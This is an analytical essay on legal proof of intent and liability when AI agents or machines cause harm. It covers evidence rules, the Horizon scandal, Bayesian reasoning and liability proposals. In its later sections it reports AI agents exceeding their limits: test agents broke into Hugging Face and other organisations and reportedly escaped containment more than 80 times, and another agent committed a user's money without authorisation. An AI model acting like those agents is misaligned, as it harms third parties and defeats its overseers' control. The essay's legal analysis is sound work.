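The rule against hearsay may also apply. It generally keeps out statements made outside court when a party offers them as true. It covers only statements by people, so a wheel-speed reading is not hearsay. The dispatcher's message is a person's statement, but the prosecutors can use it against him because it is his own. An AI agent's transcript is harder to classify because it mixes the user's words with the model's interpretation of them.

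### When software supplies the opinion

An expert who presents the simulation must satisfy Rule 702. The judge must find it more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. Testimony based on Cano Córdoba and colleagues' intention-quotient would probably have difficulty meeting that standard, since they chose its thresholds themselves and tested it only on simulated cars. A judge might let an expert testify that the robot had room to avoid the woman, but not that it "intended" to hit her.

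Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply when a party offers a program's output without an expert. For example, a police officer might give a chatbot the log and the messages, then testify that, according to the chatbot, the dispatcher had meant to hurt her. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes the committee's attempt to close this gap in the federal rules with a new Rule 707. The version published in August 2025 applied Rule 702's tests to "machine-generated" evidence that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it.

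The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) heard testimony at two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. Many critics thought "machine-generated" was too broad. WLF (2026), a free-market legal foundation, objected that the term, taken literally, would cover any computer printout. Commentators also disagreed about whether AI evidence should ever be admissible without an expert to explain it.

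The committee's redraft covers only AI and requires advance notice to the other side. It would normally require an expert to show that the system is reliable, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Under the draft note, judges should consider what records the system keeps or deletes, whether anyone can reproduce its output, and whether the opponent and independent evaluators have access to the system. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude that result unless an expert can show that the system has a low error rate.

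The error-rate condition would be hard to meet for a tool that claims to detect intent. Measuring the rate requires many incidents in which the true state of mind is known, and such incidents are scarce. Convictions are a poor substitute because some are wrong.

Rule 707 is not in force. On 7 May 2026 the committee decided to consult technical experts in the autumn before publishing another version. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) said any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's later report, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

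Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). The committee thought hearsay law a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program. But Bellin argues that the hearsay rules are well suited to sorting AI evidence, because courts already use them to decide which out-of-court statements a jury may hear. If an agent wrote, "The user wants her frightened," prosecutors would need a hearsay exception under Bellin's proposal to use that line as proof that the user wanted her frightened. They could still use it to show what the dispatcher had read on his screen before he told the agent to continue.

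The dispatcher might also say that somebody used AI to fabricate his angry message. The committee has a working draft of a rule for such claims, Rule 901(c). Under the draft, he would first have to produce evidence from which a reasonable person could find that the message was fake. If he did, the prosecutors would have to show that the message was more likely authentic than not, which is a higher standard than usual.

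The committee is holding this draft back because courts have seen few such disputes. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports a 2026 survey in which only 15 of 931 federal judges said a litigant had challenged a recording or photograph before them as a deepfake. The survey couldn't count fakes that nobody noticed. One judge told the researchers about a Texas indictment that relied on audiovisual material fabricated by an informant, though nobody has established that the informant used AI. At the committee's October meeting, an OpenAI lawyer doubted that science would ever provide a way to detect AI images. If she is right, courts will have to rely more on a file's history, including hashes deposited with third parties before the dispute began.

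### The English presumption and Horizon

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 previously required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected its output. Parliament repealed the section in 1999 on the Law Commission's advice.

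In the same year, the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from the technology company Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office often prosecuted the sub-postmaster who ran it, usually for theft and false accounting, which both require dishonesty. Prosecutors used the reported shortfall as proof that money was missing, and then as a reason to believe the sub-postmaster had taken it.

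The presumption that computers work correctly allowed the Post Office to prosecute sub-postmasters using Horizon data without first proving that Horizon worked. Sub-postmasters could challenge the presumption, but, as Solicitors Journal points out, they were not IT experts and lacked the forensic accounting skills to find a fault. The Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of known bugs. In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra of theft, and she went to prison while pregnant.

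Some sub-postmasters signed accounts they knew did not match the cash, because they could not otherwise continue trading. The claim that they did so to hide a theft relied on shortfalls reported by Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. In 2019 a High Court judge found that Horizon had contained bugs that could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu, its supplier, could alter branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024.

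Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption that computer evidence is reliable between January and April 2025. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69, arguing that the presumption had in effect reversed the burden of proof in some cases. According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), she withdrew the amendment after the minister suggested there might be another way forward. By March, the House of Lords was discussing changes to the rules of court procedure instead. One peer complained that this left the "absurdity" of the presumption in place, according to Parallel Parliament.

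Restoring section 69 might not be enough. Post Office branches used an earlier program called Capture in the 1990s, while the section was still in force, and the government has since agreed to compensate people affected by its faults. Baroness Kidron asked in the March debate how defendants could make their case without proper access to the system behind the evidence. A defendant whose AI agent did the damage would need access to at least the prompts, the transcript and the version of the model that was running.

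### Combining the evidence

Once the judge admits the evidence, the jury has to combine it. The figures in this example are invented. A driver overrides his car's automation, accelerates and hits a man he knows. Among similar collisions, one is deliberate for every 1,000 accidents, so the prior odds of deliberate harm are 1 to 1,000.

The crash data shows a pattern found in 60% of deliberate collisions and 0.5% of accidents, which makes it 120 times likelier if the driver acted deliberately. This figure is the likelihood ratio. Investigators then find that he had sent the man a threatening message. That happens in 25% of deliberate collisions and 0.5% of accidents, a ratio of 50. Each ratio multiplies the odds:

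new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The crash data raises the odds to 0.12 to 1, a probability of about 11%. The message raises them to 6 to 1, or about 86%. The same calculation is easier to follow with a large number of imaginary collisions:

| Collisions | Deliberate | Accidental | Share that are deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| With this crash data | 600 | 5,000 | 11% |
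| With this crash data and a threat | 150 | 25 | 86% |

A juror who hears that only 0.5% of accidents produce such crash data may conclude that there is a 0.5% chance this was an accident. On the crash data alone, the chance is about 89%. The juror's mistake, which lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy, is to ignore how common accidents are to begin with.

The result also depends on the prior odds, which are hard to establish. Prior odds of 1 to 100 would have given a final probability of about 98%, while odds of 1 to 5,000 would have given about 55%.

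Multiplying the two ratios is valid only if the crash data and the message are independent once we know whether the collision was deliberate. They may not be, because a driver in a bitter quarrel may be more likely both to send a threat and to panic and drive badly when he sees the other man. If 250 of the 5,000 accidents with this crash data involved a threat, instead of 25, the probability of deliberate harm would be 150 out of 400, or about 38%, and the evidence would no longer satisfy even the civil standard.

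In *People v. Collins*, a California prosecutor multiplied made-up probabilities for features such as a beard, a moustache and a partly yellow car, and told the jury there was a 1 in 12 million chance that a random couple would match the robbers. Many bearded men also have moustaches, so he was partly counting the same feature twice. The state's supreme court reversed the conviction in 1968.

Expert opinions can cause similar double counting. The medical examiner in the Shirilla case received phone transcripts before he reclassified the deaths as homicides. A court that treated his classification and the messages as separate evidence of intent would count some of the messages twice.

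If the two items in the car example really are independent, 86% is enough for an ordinary civil claim but should not be enough for a criminal conviction. Of the 175 drivers in the last row of the table, 25 had an accident, so a court that convicted all of them would convict one innocent driver for every six guilty ones.

Courts seldom express reasonable doubt as a number. They would have to state how many wrongful convictions they would accept, and jurors would still have no agreed way to choose the prior odds. In *R v Adams* (1996), an English rape case, the defence taught the jury to use Bayes' theorem to combine the DNA evidence with the other evidence. The Court of Appeal objected that this plunged jurors into "inappropriate and unnecessary realms of theory and complexity". The worry about false precision is fair, but jurors who avoid numbers still have to combine the evidence, and can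 make the same mistakes unnoticed. A calculation is probably most useful to investigators, who can see which assumption matters most and look for more evidence on it.

### When a coincidence looks like a plan

Repeated incidents can make an innocent person look guilty. In 2001 a hospital in The Hague began to suspect the nurse Lucia de Berk after a baby died. Staff searched earlier records for deaths and emergencies that now seemed suspicious. On her ward they counted eight incidents in 1,029 shifts, all during the 142 shifts she worked. A statistician combined this with figures from two other wards and put the probability of such a coincidence at 1 in 342 million.

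A court sentenced de Berk to life in prison in 2003, and an appeal court convicted her of seven murders and three attempted murders in 2004. The appeal judges said they had not relied on the calculation, but they did use the pattern. Once they had decided she had murdered some of the patients, they accepted weaker evidence about the others. They also treated a diary entry about a "compulsion" as a sign of guilt, although she said it referred to reading tarot cards. A court acquitted her in 2010 after new medical evidence suggested the deaths could have been natural.

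The count was unreliable because people classified the incidents when they already suspected de Berk. An emergency could look more suspicious to someone who knew she had been on duty. A simpler comparison was evidence against the suspicion, since six children died on the ward in the three years she worked there and seven in the three years before.

The calculation was also wrong, because the statistician had multiplied the probabilities from the different wards, which makes anyone who works on several wards look more suspicious. A nurse with an ordinary probability of one half on each of 20 wards would get a figure of about 1 in a million. The statisticians Richard Gill and Piet Groeneboom later estimated, allowing for normal differences between nurses, that about 1 innocent nurse in 25 could experience a similar run of incidents. Even if the figure of 1 in 342 million had been correct, it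 would not have been the probability that she was innocent. To estimate that, the court would also have had to consider how rarely nurses murder their patients.

*Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, a 2022 Royal Statistical Society report on investigations of suspected medical misconduct, recommended that the people who decide which deaths are suspicious should not know who was on duty. It warned investigators to look for other causes of a cluster of deaths, such as differences in staffing or in how ill the patients were, and urged them to involve independent statisticians early.

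The same problem could arise with a fleet of delivery robots. In another invented example, one dispatcher handled a fifth of the runs but was responsible for eight of the 14 collisions:

| Runs | Collisions: suspected dispatcher | Collisions: everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8 in 2,000 | 6 in 8,000 |
| At dusk | 8 in 1,600 | 4 in 800 |
| By day | 0 in 400 | 2 in 7,200 |

His overall collision rate is more than five times everyone else's. But he mostly worked at dusk, when the robots' cameras performed poorly, and at dusk his rate was the same as his colleagues', one collision in 200 runs. The cluster is evidence of a camera problem, though an investigator who saw only the overall rate might have spent months looking for his motive.

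### When repetition is good evidence

Repetition can still be powerful evidence against an accident. In 1915 an English court tried George Joseph Smith for the murder of Bessie Mundy, who had drowned in her bath. The judge let the jury hear that two women Smith married later had drowned in the same way, and that he stood to gain financially from each death. The court did not have to rely on a suspicious colleague to classify these deaths, as happened with the incidents in de Berk's case. Such drownings are rare, and the three had no obvious shared cause except Smith. American courts also allow this kind of evidence. Rule 404(b) forbids prosecutors to use a defendant's other acts to show bad character, but allows them to use those acts to prove intent or the absence of an accident.

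Repeated incidents are harder to count as evidence when a machine causes them, because software can repeat a single mistake many times, as it did at Knight Capital. Before treating 40 robot collisions as 40 separate pieces of evidence, an investigator should check whether they all followed the same update. Sub-postmasters across the country reported unexplained shortfalls after the Post Office introduced Horizon, which should have raised suspicion about the system. The Post Office prosecuted them one at a time, which made it hard for each court to see the pattern.

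A sound comparison needs a complete record, including the runs on which nothing happened. Investigators should define what counts as an incident before they look at who was in charge. They also need a comparison group that worked under similar conditions. In Coscia's case, his small orders served as the comparison for his large ones. Investigators should then test their suspicion on incidents that did not prompt it, such as the previous year's collisions, because any large set of records contains some striking pattern.

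Repeated collisions can be evidence of what a person knew, even if each one was an accident. If the dispatcher received a report after each collision at dusk, those reports could support a finding of recklessness, even if his collision rate was no worse than anyone else's. The investigator would then have to ask whether his colleagues, and whoever decided to keep the robots running after dark, also knew of the risk.

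## Should the law require proof of intent at all?

Investigators sometimes collect every available record and still can't show that anyone meant the harm. Suppose a robot learns to nudge people aside because its operator rewards it for fast delivery, and it breaks a woman's hip. The evidence suggests that the operator wanted parcels delivered on time and had never seen the robot touch anyone. Whether anyone is legally responsible for her injury depends on what the law requires her, or a prosecutor, to prove. Legislators and scholars disagree about what that should be, and the AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 have given them real cases to argue over.

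### The case for keeping intent

The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans certain uses of AI only when someone intends a bad result. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* prohibits developing or deploying a system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" self-harm, violence or crime. The act also bans deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A disparate impact, meaning a worse outcome for a protected group, is not enough by itself to prove that intent. The ban on using AI to infringe constitutional rights applies only if infringement was the "sole intent", so a company that also wanted to make money could argue that the ban doesn't apply.

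In *Texas adopts the Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025), the law firm DLA Piper described the intent standard as part of an attempt to be friendlier to innovation. Fairness is a better argument for it. If an employer's recruitment software rejects more women than men because it learned from old hiring decisions, somebody should correct the software and perhaps compensate the applicants. But it would be false to say that the employer discriminated deliberately.

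An intent requirement also protects developers who make honest mistakes, and the Texas act adds more protection. The state attorney general must give a company 60 days' notice before suing, and can't sue if the company fixes the violation and documents the fix in that time. Victims can't sue under the act. The attorney general also can't seek a penalty over a system that nobody has deployed, so internal tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face intrusion might be exempt from penalties.

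Kash Patel, the FBI's director, took a similar position at a congressional hearing in September 2026. According to ABC News, he said the bureau should pursue people who created rogue models "for the specific purpose and with the intention to commit a criminal act". He called this partly a question of resources, and added that nobody should punish a developer whose lawful product a criminal had altered. That is fair to the developer, but it doesn't apply to the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running the models itself and no criminal had altered them.

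The main objection to an intent requirement is that it rewards ignorance. An operator who never asks how the robot saves time can't have intended the nudging. Vague instructions also help the operator, and Köbis and colleagues found that people request more cheating from a machine when they only have to set a goal. The Texas act partly addresses this problem by giving a defence to companies that discover their own violations through testing, but a company that never tests also has little to fear, because there is no intent to prove. The doctrine of wilful blindness applies only to people who already suspect something.

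The act also gives the attorney general rather weak tools for finding intent. Four of the eight items he can demand are "high-level" descriptions of things like the system's purpose and outputs, and the company can write these descriptions after the complaint. He can ask for other documents if they are reasonably necessary, and those are more likely to include an incriminating prompt.

### Removing autonomy as an excuse

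California took a different approach for civil cases with AB 316, now section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, which also took effect in January 2026. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". They can still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and how far other people were at fault.

Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, cited cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide. In a statement from her office, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), she called the law "a simple but powerful guardrail".

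The law may be less powerful than it looks. The robot's operator could not argue in a Californian court that the robot was to blame because it had taught itself to nudge people. But the operator could use the same facts to argue that nobody could have foreseen a robot learning to do that, which is a permitted defence. The woman would still have to prove the rest of her case. The law's clearest effect is to stop defendants from shifting blame to the machine as if it were a separate wrongdoer.

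AB 316 also doesn't settle how to divide responsibility between a user and a developer, as Yao (2026) points out in *Acting with AI*. In one of Yao's examples, Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao would check the log for where the agent departed from the task Heyneman had authorised, and whether it ever showed him the plan to buy a sponsorship. It would be hard to excuse a developer who let the agent commit that much money without asking the user, or a user who had told it to spend whatever was necessary.

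A lawsuit over the Hugging Face intrusion is testing how far AB 316 reaches. On 29 September 2026, a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the complaint combines AB 316 with California's computer crime law, which covers people who "knowingly" access a system without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

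AB 316 may stop OpenAI from blaming its agents, but LASST would still have to prove the knowledge that the computer crime law requires. LASST alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The alert that OpenAI's staff received in June partly supports this. But OpenAI could have known that agents were misbehaving on its own network without knowing that they would enter someone else's. AB 316 also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and the agents attacked Hugging Face, so LASST may have to explain how they harmed LASST.

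### Judging conduct instead of minds

Other proposals would make the operator's state of mind less important. The Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin warn in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that rules based on intent might shield the use of AI from liability, because AI programs don't have intentions in the way humans do. They would hold the people who design, deploy and use AI to objective standards, such as a duty of reasonable care. Courts could also presume that people intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions.

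Ayres and Balkin give the example of defamation. An American public figure who sues for libel must prove actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. If a language model invented the accusation, the claim could fail because the model had no such state of mind. They argue that the malice rule protects people's freedom to discuss public affairs, and that a program has no such freedom to protect. They would treat the model more like a defective product and ask whether the companies behind it took reasonable steps, such as filtering its output.

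This is a convincing way to decide who pays, but the users of a program do have freedom to protect. A developer that feared a lawsuit over every statement its model made up might stop the model from discussing politicians at all.

In the robot case, a court applying an objective standard would ask whether a reasonable operator would have tested how the robot behaved around pedestrians. That question is much easier to answer than what the operator was thinking. But if the court asked nothing else, it would treat an operator who forgot the test the same as one who skipped it hoping somebody would get hurt.

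Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, keep the word "intent" but argue that the law has never used it simply to describe a mental state. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had agreed in writing to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct reasonably suggested that he was serious. American statutes likewise accept contracts that software makes without human review, and the decision to deploy the software supplies the intent. Gervais and Nay propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. The court would then attribute that conduct to an identifiable person or company.

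Researchers also tested whether AI agents kept pursuing a goal after repeated failures, and whether the agents devised negotiating strategies nobody had programmed. Such experiments can help establish a system's functional intent, and they show how far its behaviour can depart from its instructions.

Judging intent by outward conduct works well in contract law, because the other side can rely only on what it sees, but the case for it is weaker in punishment. Zehmer had to sell a farm, but he was not convicted of a crime. A jury that heard an agent's conduct was legally "intentional" might assume that its operator was malicious. In criminal law, Gervais and Nay therefore favour targeted use of recklessness and endangerment offences. These offences can apply to the decision to deploy a dangerous system, which a person made.

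### Inferring fault from the system's features

Mukherjee and Chang look for a precedent in Roman law, under which a slave could do business but had no legal personality. The master was fully liable for a deal he had ordered. If the deal merely concerned a fund he had given the slave to manage, he was liable only up to the fund's value. Their proposal, Operational Agency, would also connect the acts of a system without legal personality to the people behind it. Courts would treat the system's goal-directedness as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for the standard of care.

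A collision involving an autonomous vehicle is one of their five case studies. They also mention the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, where prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, as an example of blame falling on the nearest human. The facts of that crash give a good idea of how the proxies would work:

- **Goal-directedness:** the car was following its route, and nothing suggests that it was aiming at the pedestrian.
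- **Prediction:** the software kept discarding its history of her movements, so it predicted her path badly.
- **Safety features:** Uber had added a pause before emergency braking and switched off Volvo's own system.

A court that considered these features would find no sign of intent to harm, but it would have good reason to ask who at Uber had approved the pause. That seems fairer than looking only at the safety driver, though it doesn't excuse her for watching her phone.

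The safety proxy is probably the most useful in practice, because people choose safety features and often record why. The system's predictions are a less reliable guide to what anyone foresaw. A car may predict, half a second ahead, a collision that no engineer imagined. Conversely, Uber's software made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, but its engineers surely knew that people do this.

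### Paying without proof of fault

Under strict liability, the woman would have to prove that the robot injured her, but not that anyone was careless. Gabriel Weil argues that developing the most advanced AI belongs in the same legal class as keeping wild animals, so developers should pay for the damage however careful they were. Slabe (2026) sympathises with this view in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, especially where the main aim is compensation.

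One advantage of strict liability is that it gives companies more reason to study their own risks. A commenter on *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a LessWrong post, pointed out that negligence rules can discourage such studies, because a victim could later use the results against the company. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a robot has a fault that will cause £1 million of harm, and a £20,000 test would reveal the fault in time for a cheap repair. Under strict liability, skipping the test costs the operator £50,000 on average, so the test is worth buying. If victims have to prove carelessness and succeed only one time in five, skipping it costs £10,000 on average, which is less than the price of the test.

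The LessWrong post would extend this approach to crime. If an AI system did something that would be criminal for a person, the company deploying it would be guilty, and where the offence required intent, the court would look for that intent in the AI. One commenter replied that if his dog bit someone, he should pay the medical bills, but the law shouldn't treat him as though he had bitten the victim. The original poster thought an AI was more like an employee than a dog. Another commenter answered that, even so, American prosecutors would be unlikely to charge a company over one employee's misconduct.

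The dog owner's argument seems right. Strict liability is a good way to compensate victims, but it doesn't identify wrongdoers. If a dispatcher had used the robot to attack the woman, his employer's insurer might pay her quickly, and nobody in the civil case would need to search his phone. She should still get the money, since a court can award compensation without proof of fault while requiring proof of intent before sending anyone to prison. But prosecutors couldn't rely on her lawsuit to uncover the attack.

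### Whose mind counts in a company

When the suspect is a company, American and English law both require a human with a guilty mind, so a prosecutor has to decide whose state of mind to prove. Slabe explains that American law holds a company responsible for what employees do within the scope of their jobs and for the company's benefit. English law is narrower, and liability depends on whether a senior manager was acting within the scope of their authority.

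Proof of intent can be hard to find when knowledge is scattered. Suppose an engineer knows only that the robots' cameras fail at dusk, and a scheduler knows only that the robots run at dusk. Gervais and Nay note that courts have convicted companies by aggregating what different employees knew. This might establish that the company knew of the danger, but it can't show that the company wanted anyone hurt, because neither employee wanted that and combining their knowledge doesn't change what they wanted.

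Mihailis Diamantis would instead treat an AI system's conduct as the company's own if the company controls the system and benefits from it. Slabe objects that this would make the company's precautions irrelevant to its guilt. Prosecutors would also have to infer a state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct, which could be difficult and expensive to prove.

Slabe proposes a new offence modelled on a British one. The British offence makes a large organisation guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it proves it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Slabe's version would require the prosecution to prove that an AI system the company developed and deployed had caused harm above a set threshold. The company could avoid conviction by proving it had taken reasonable precautions. "Deployed" would include internal use, so the offence could cover tests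 like OpenAI's.

American law has some precedents for convicting people without proof of intent. The Supreme Court let senior company officers be convicted of violations by their employees, without proof that the officers knew about them, in *United States v. Dotterweich* in 1943 and again in *United States v. Park* in 1975. An officer who had been powerless to prevent the violation had a defence.

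Slabe describes the proposed offence as essentially negligence with the burden of proof reversed. The reversal makes sense because the company holds the logs, test results and messages, and would have to produce them to defend itself. But if the evidence about its precautions were evenly balanced, the court would have to convict, which is harsh while there is little agreement on what precautions are reasonable for an AI agent. The offence also wouldn't identify an employee who had deliberately evaded good safeguards, so prosecutors would still need an ordinary offence that requires proof of intent to charge that person.

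### What the 2026 intrusions have led to

Models from companies other than OpenAI also attacked outsiders. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, and Meta and Google reported similar incidents. By late September the FBI had announced no investigation, according to ABC News, though Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke criminal law.

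Legal experts who doubt that a prosecution would succeed point to the lack of evidence that anyone designed the models to hack outside networks. In the law firm Ballard Spahr's alert *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish are less sceptical. They cite a provision of the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, that covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage. They argue that it could be reckless to disable the safeguards on a model built to exploit software and leave it with a route to the internet.

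The recklessness standard applies only to the damage, so a prosecutor would still have to prove that someone intended the unauthorised access. OpenAI's instructions covered only the test targets. Cohen and colleagues cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which a court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-replicating program had spread across university, government and military computers without further direction. But Morris had deliberately released his program onto other people's machines, even though the harm went further than he expected. There is no evidence that OpenAI wanted its agents to enter any outside system.

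No court has yet decided how to assess intent when a program rather than a person causes an intrusion, according to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. In August an appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in its claim against Perplexity, whose agents had accessed customers' Amazon accounts. Those agents were acting for human users, so the ruling offers little guidance on agents that exceed their instructions. British law may also have a gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* raises the question of whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that could cause real harm online.

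Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to weaken a safeguard, including the risks they considered and who approved it. Such a record could be a good defence against a charge of recklessness, but if it shows that somebody saw the danger and approved the test with no serious attempt to contain it, it could also be the prosecution's strongest evidence.

State authorities have moved faster than federal prosecutors. Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI in August under the state's consumer-protection laws. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company, alleging that it had "knowingly" developed advanced models without adequate monitoring and safeguards, and that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering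 subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI's experimental agents escaped containment more than 80 times, as Katz (2026) reports in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. If so, the dates matter because escapes before July would make the attack on Hugging Face much easier to foresee, while later ones would not be evidence of what OpenAI knew at the time.

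The European Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

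The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, and the Commission wouldn't have to show that either company wanted the intrusions. But the Act exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers were already disputing the Act's reach in October.

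In October Representative Lori Trahan introduced the CLAIM Act to help third parties sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The SAFE AI Act, another proposal in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Plaintiffs would then not need to prove that anyone at the company wanted an intrusion. As of early December the proposal was a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says AI companies are asking for a liability exemption, which he opposes.

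The intrusions have also revived calls in Europe for a replacement for the withdrawn AI Liability Directive, as Jahangir (2026) discusses in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. The European Parliament's centrist parties disagreed about this in October. A Green member argued that "if a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The comparison suits defective products, which the EU's new Product Liability Directive already covers. It is less helpful for claims against an operator who gave careless or malicious instructions to a product that worked properly.
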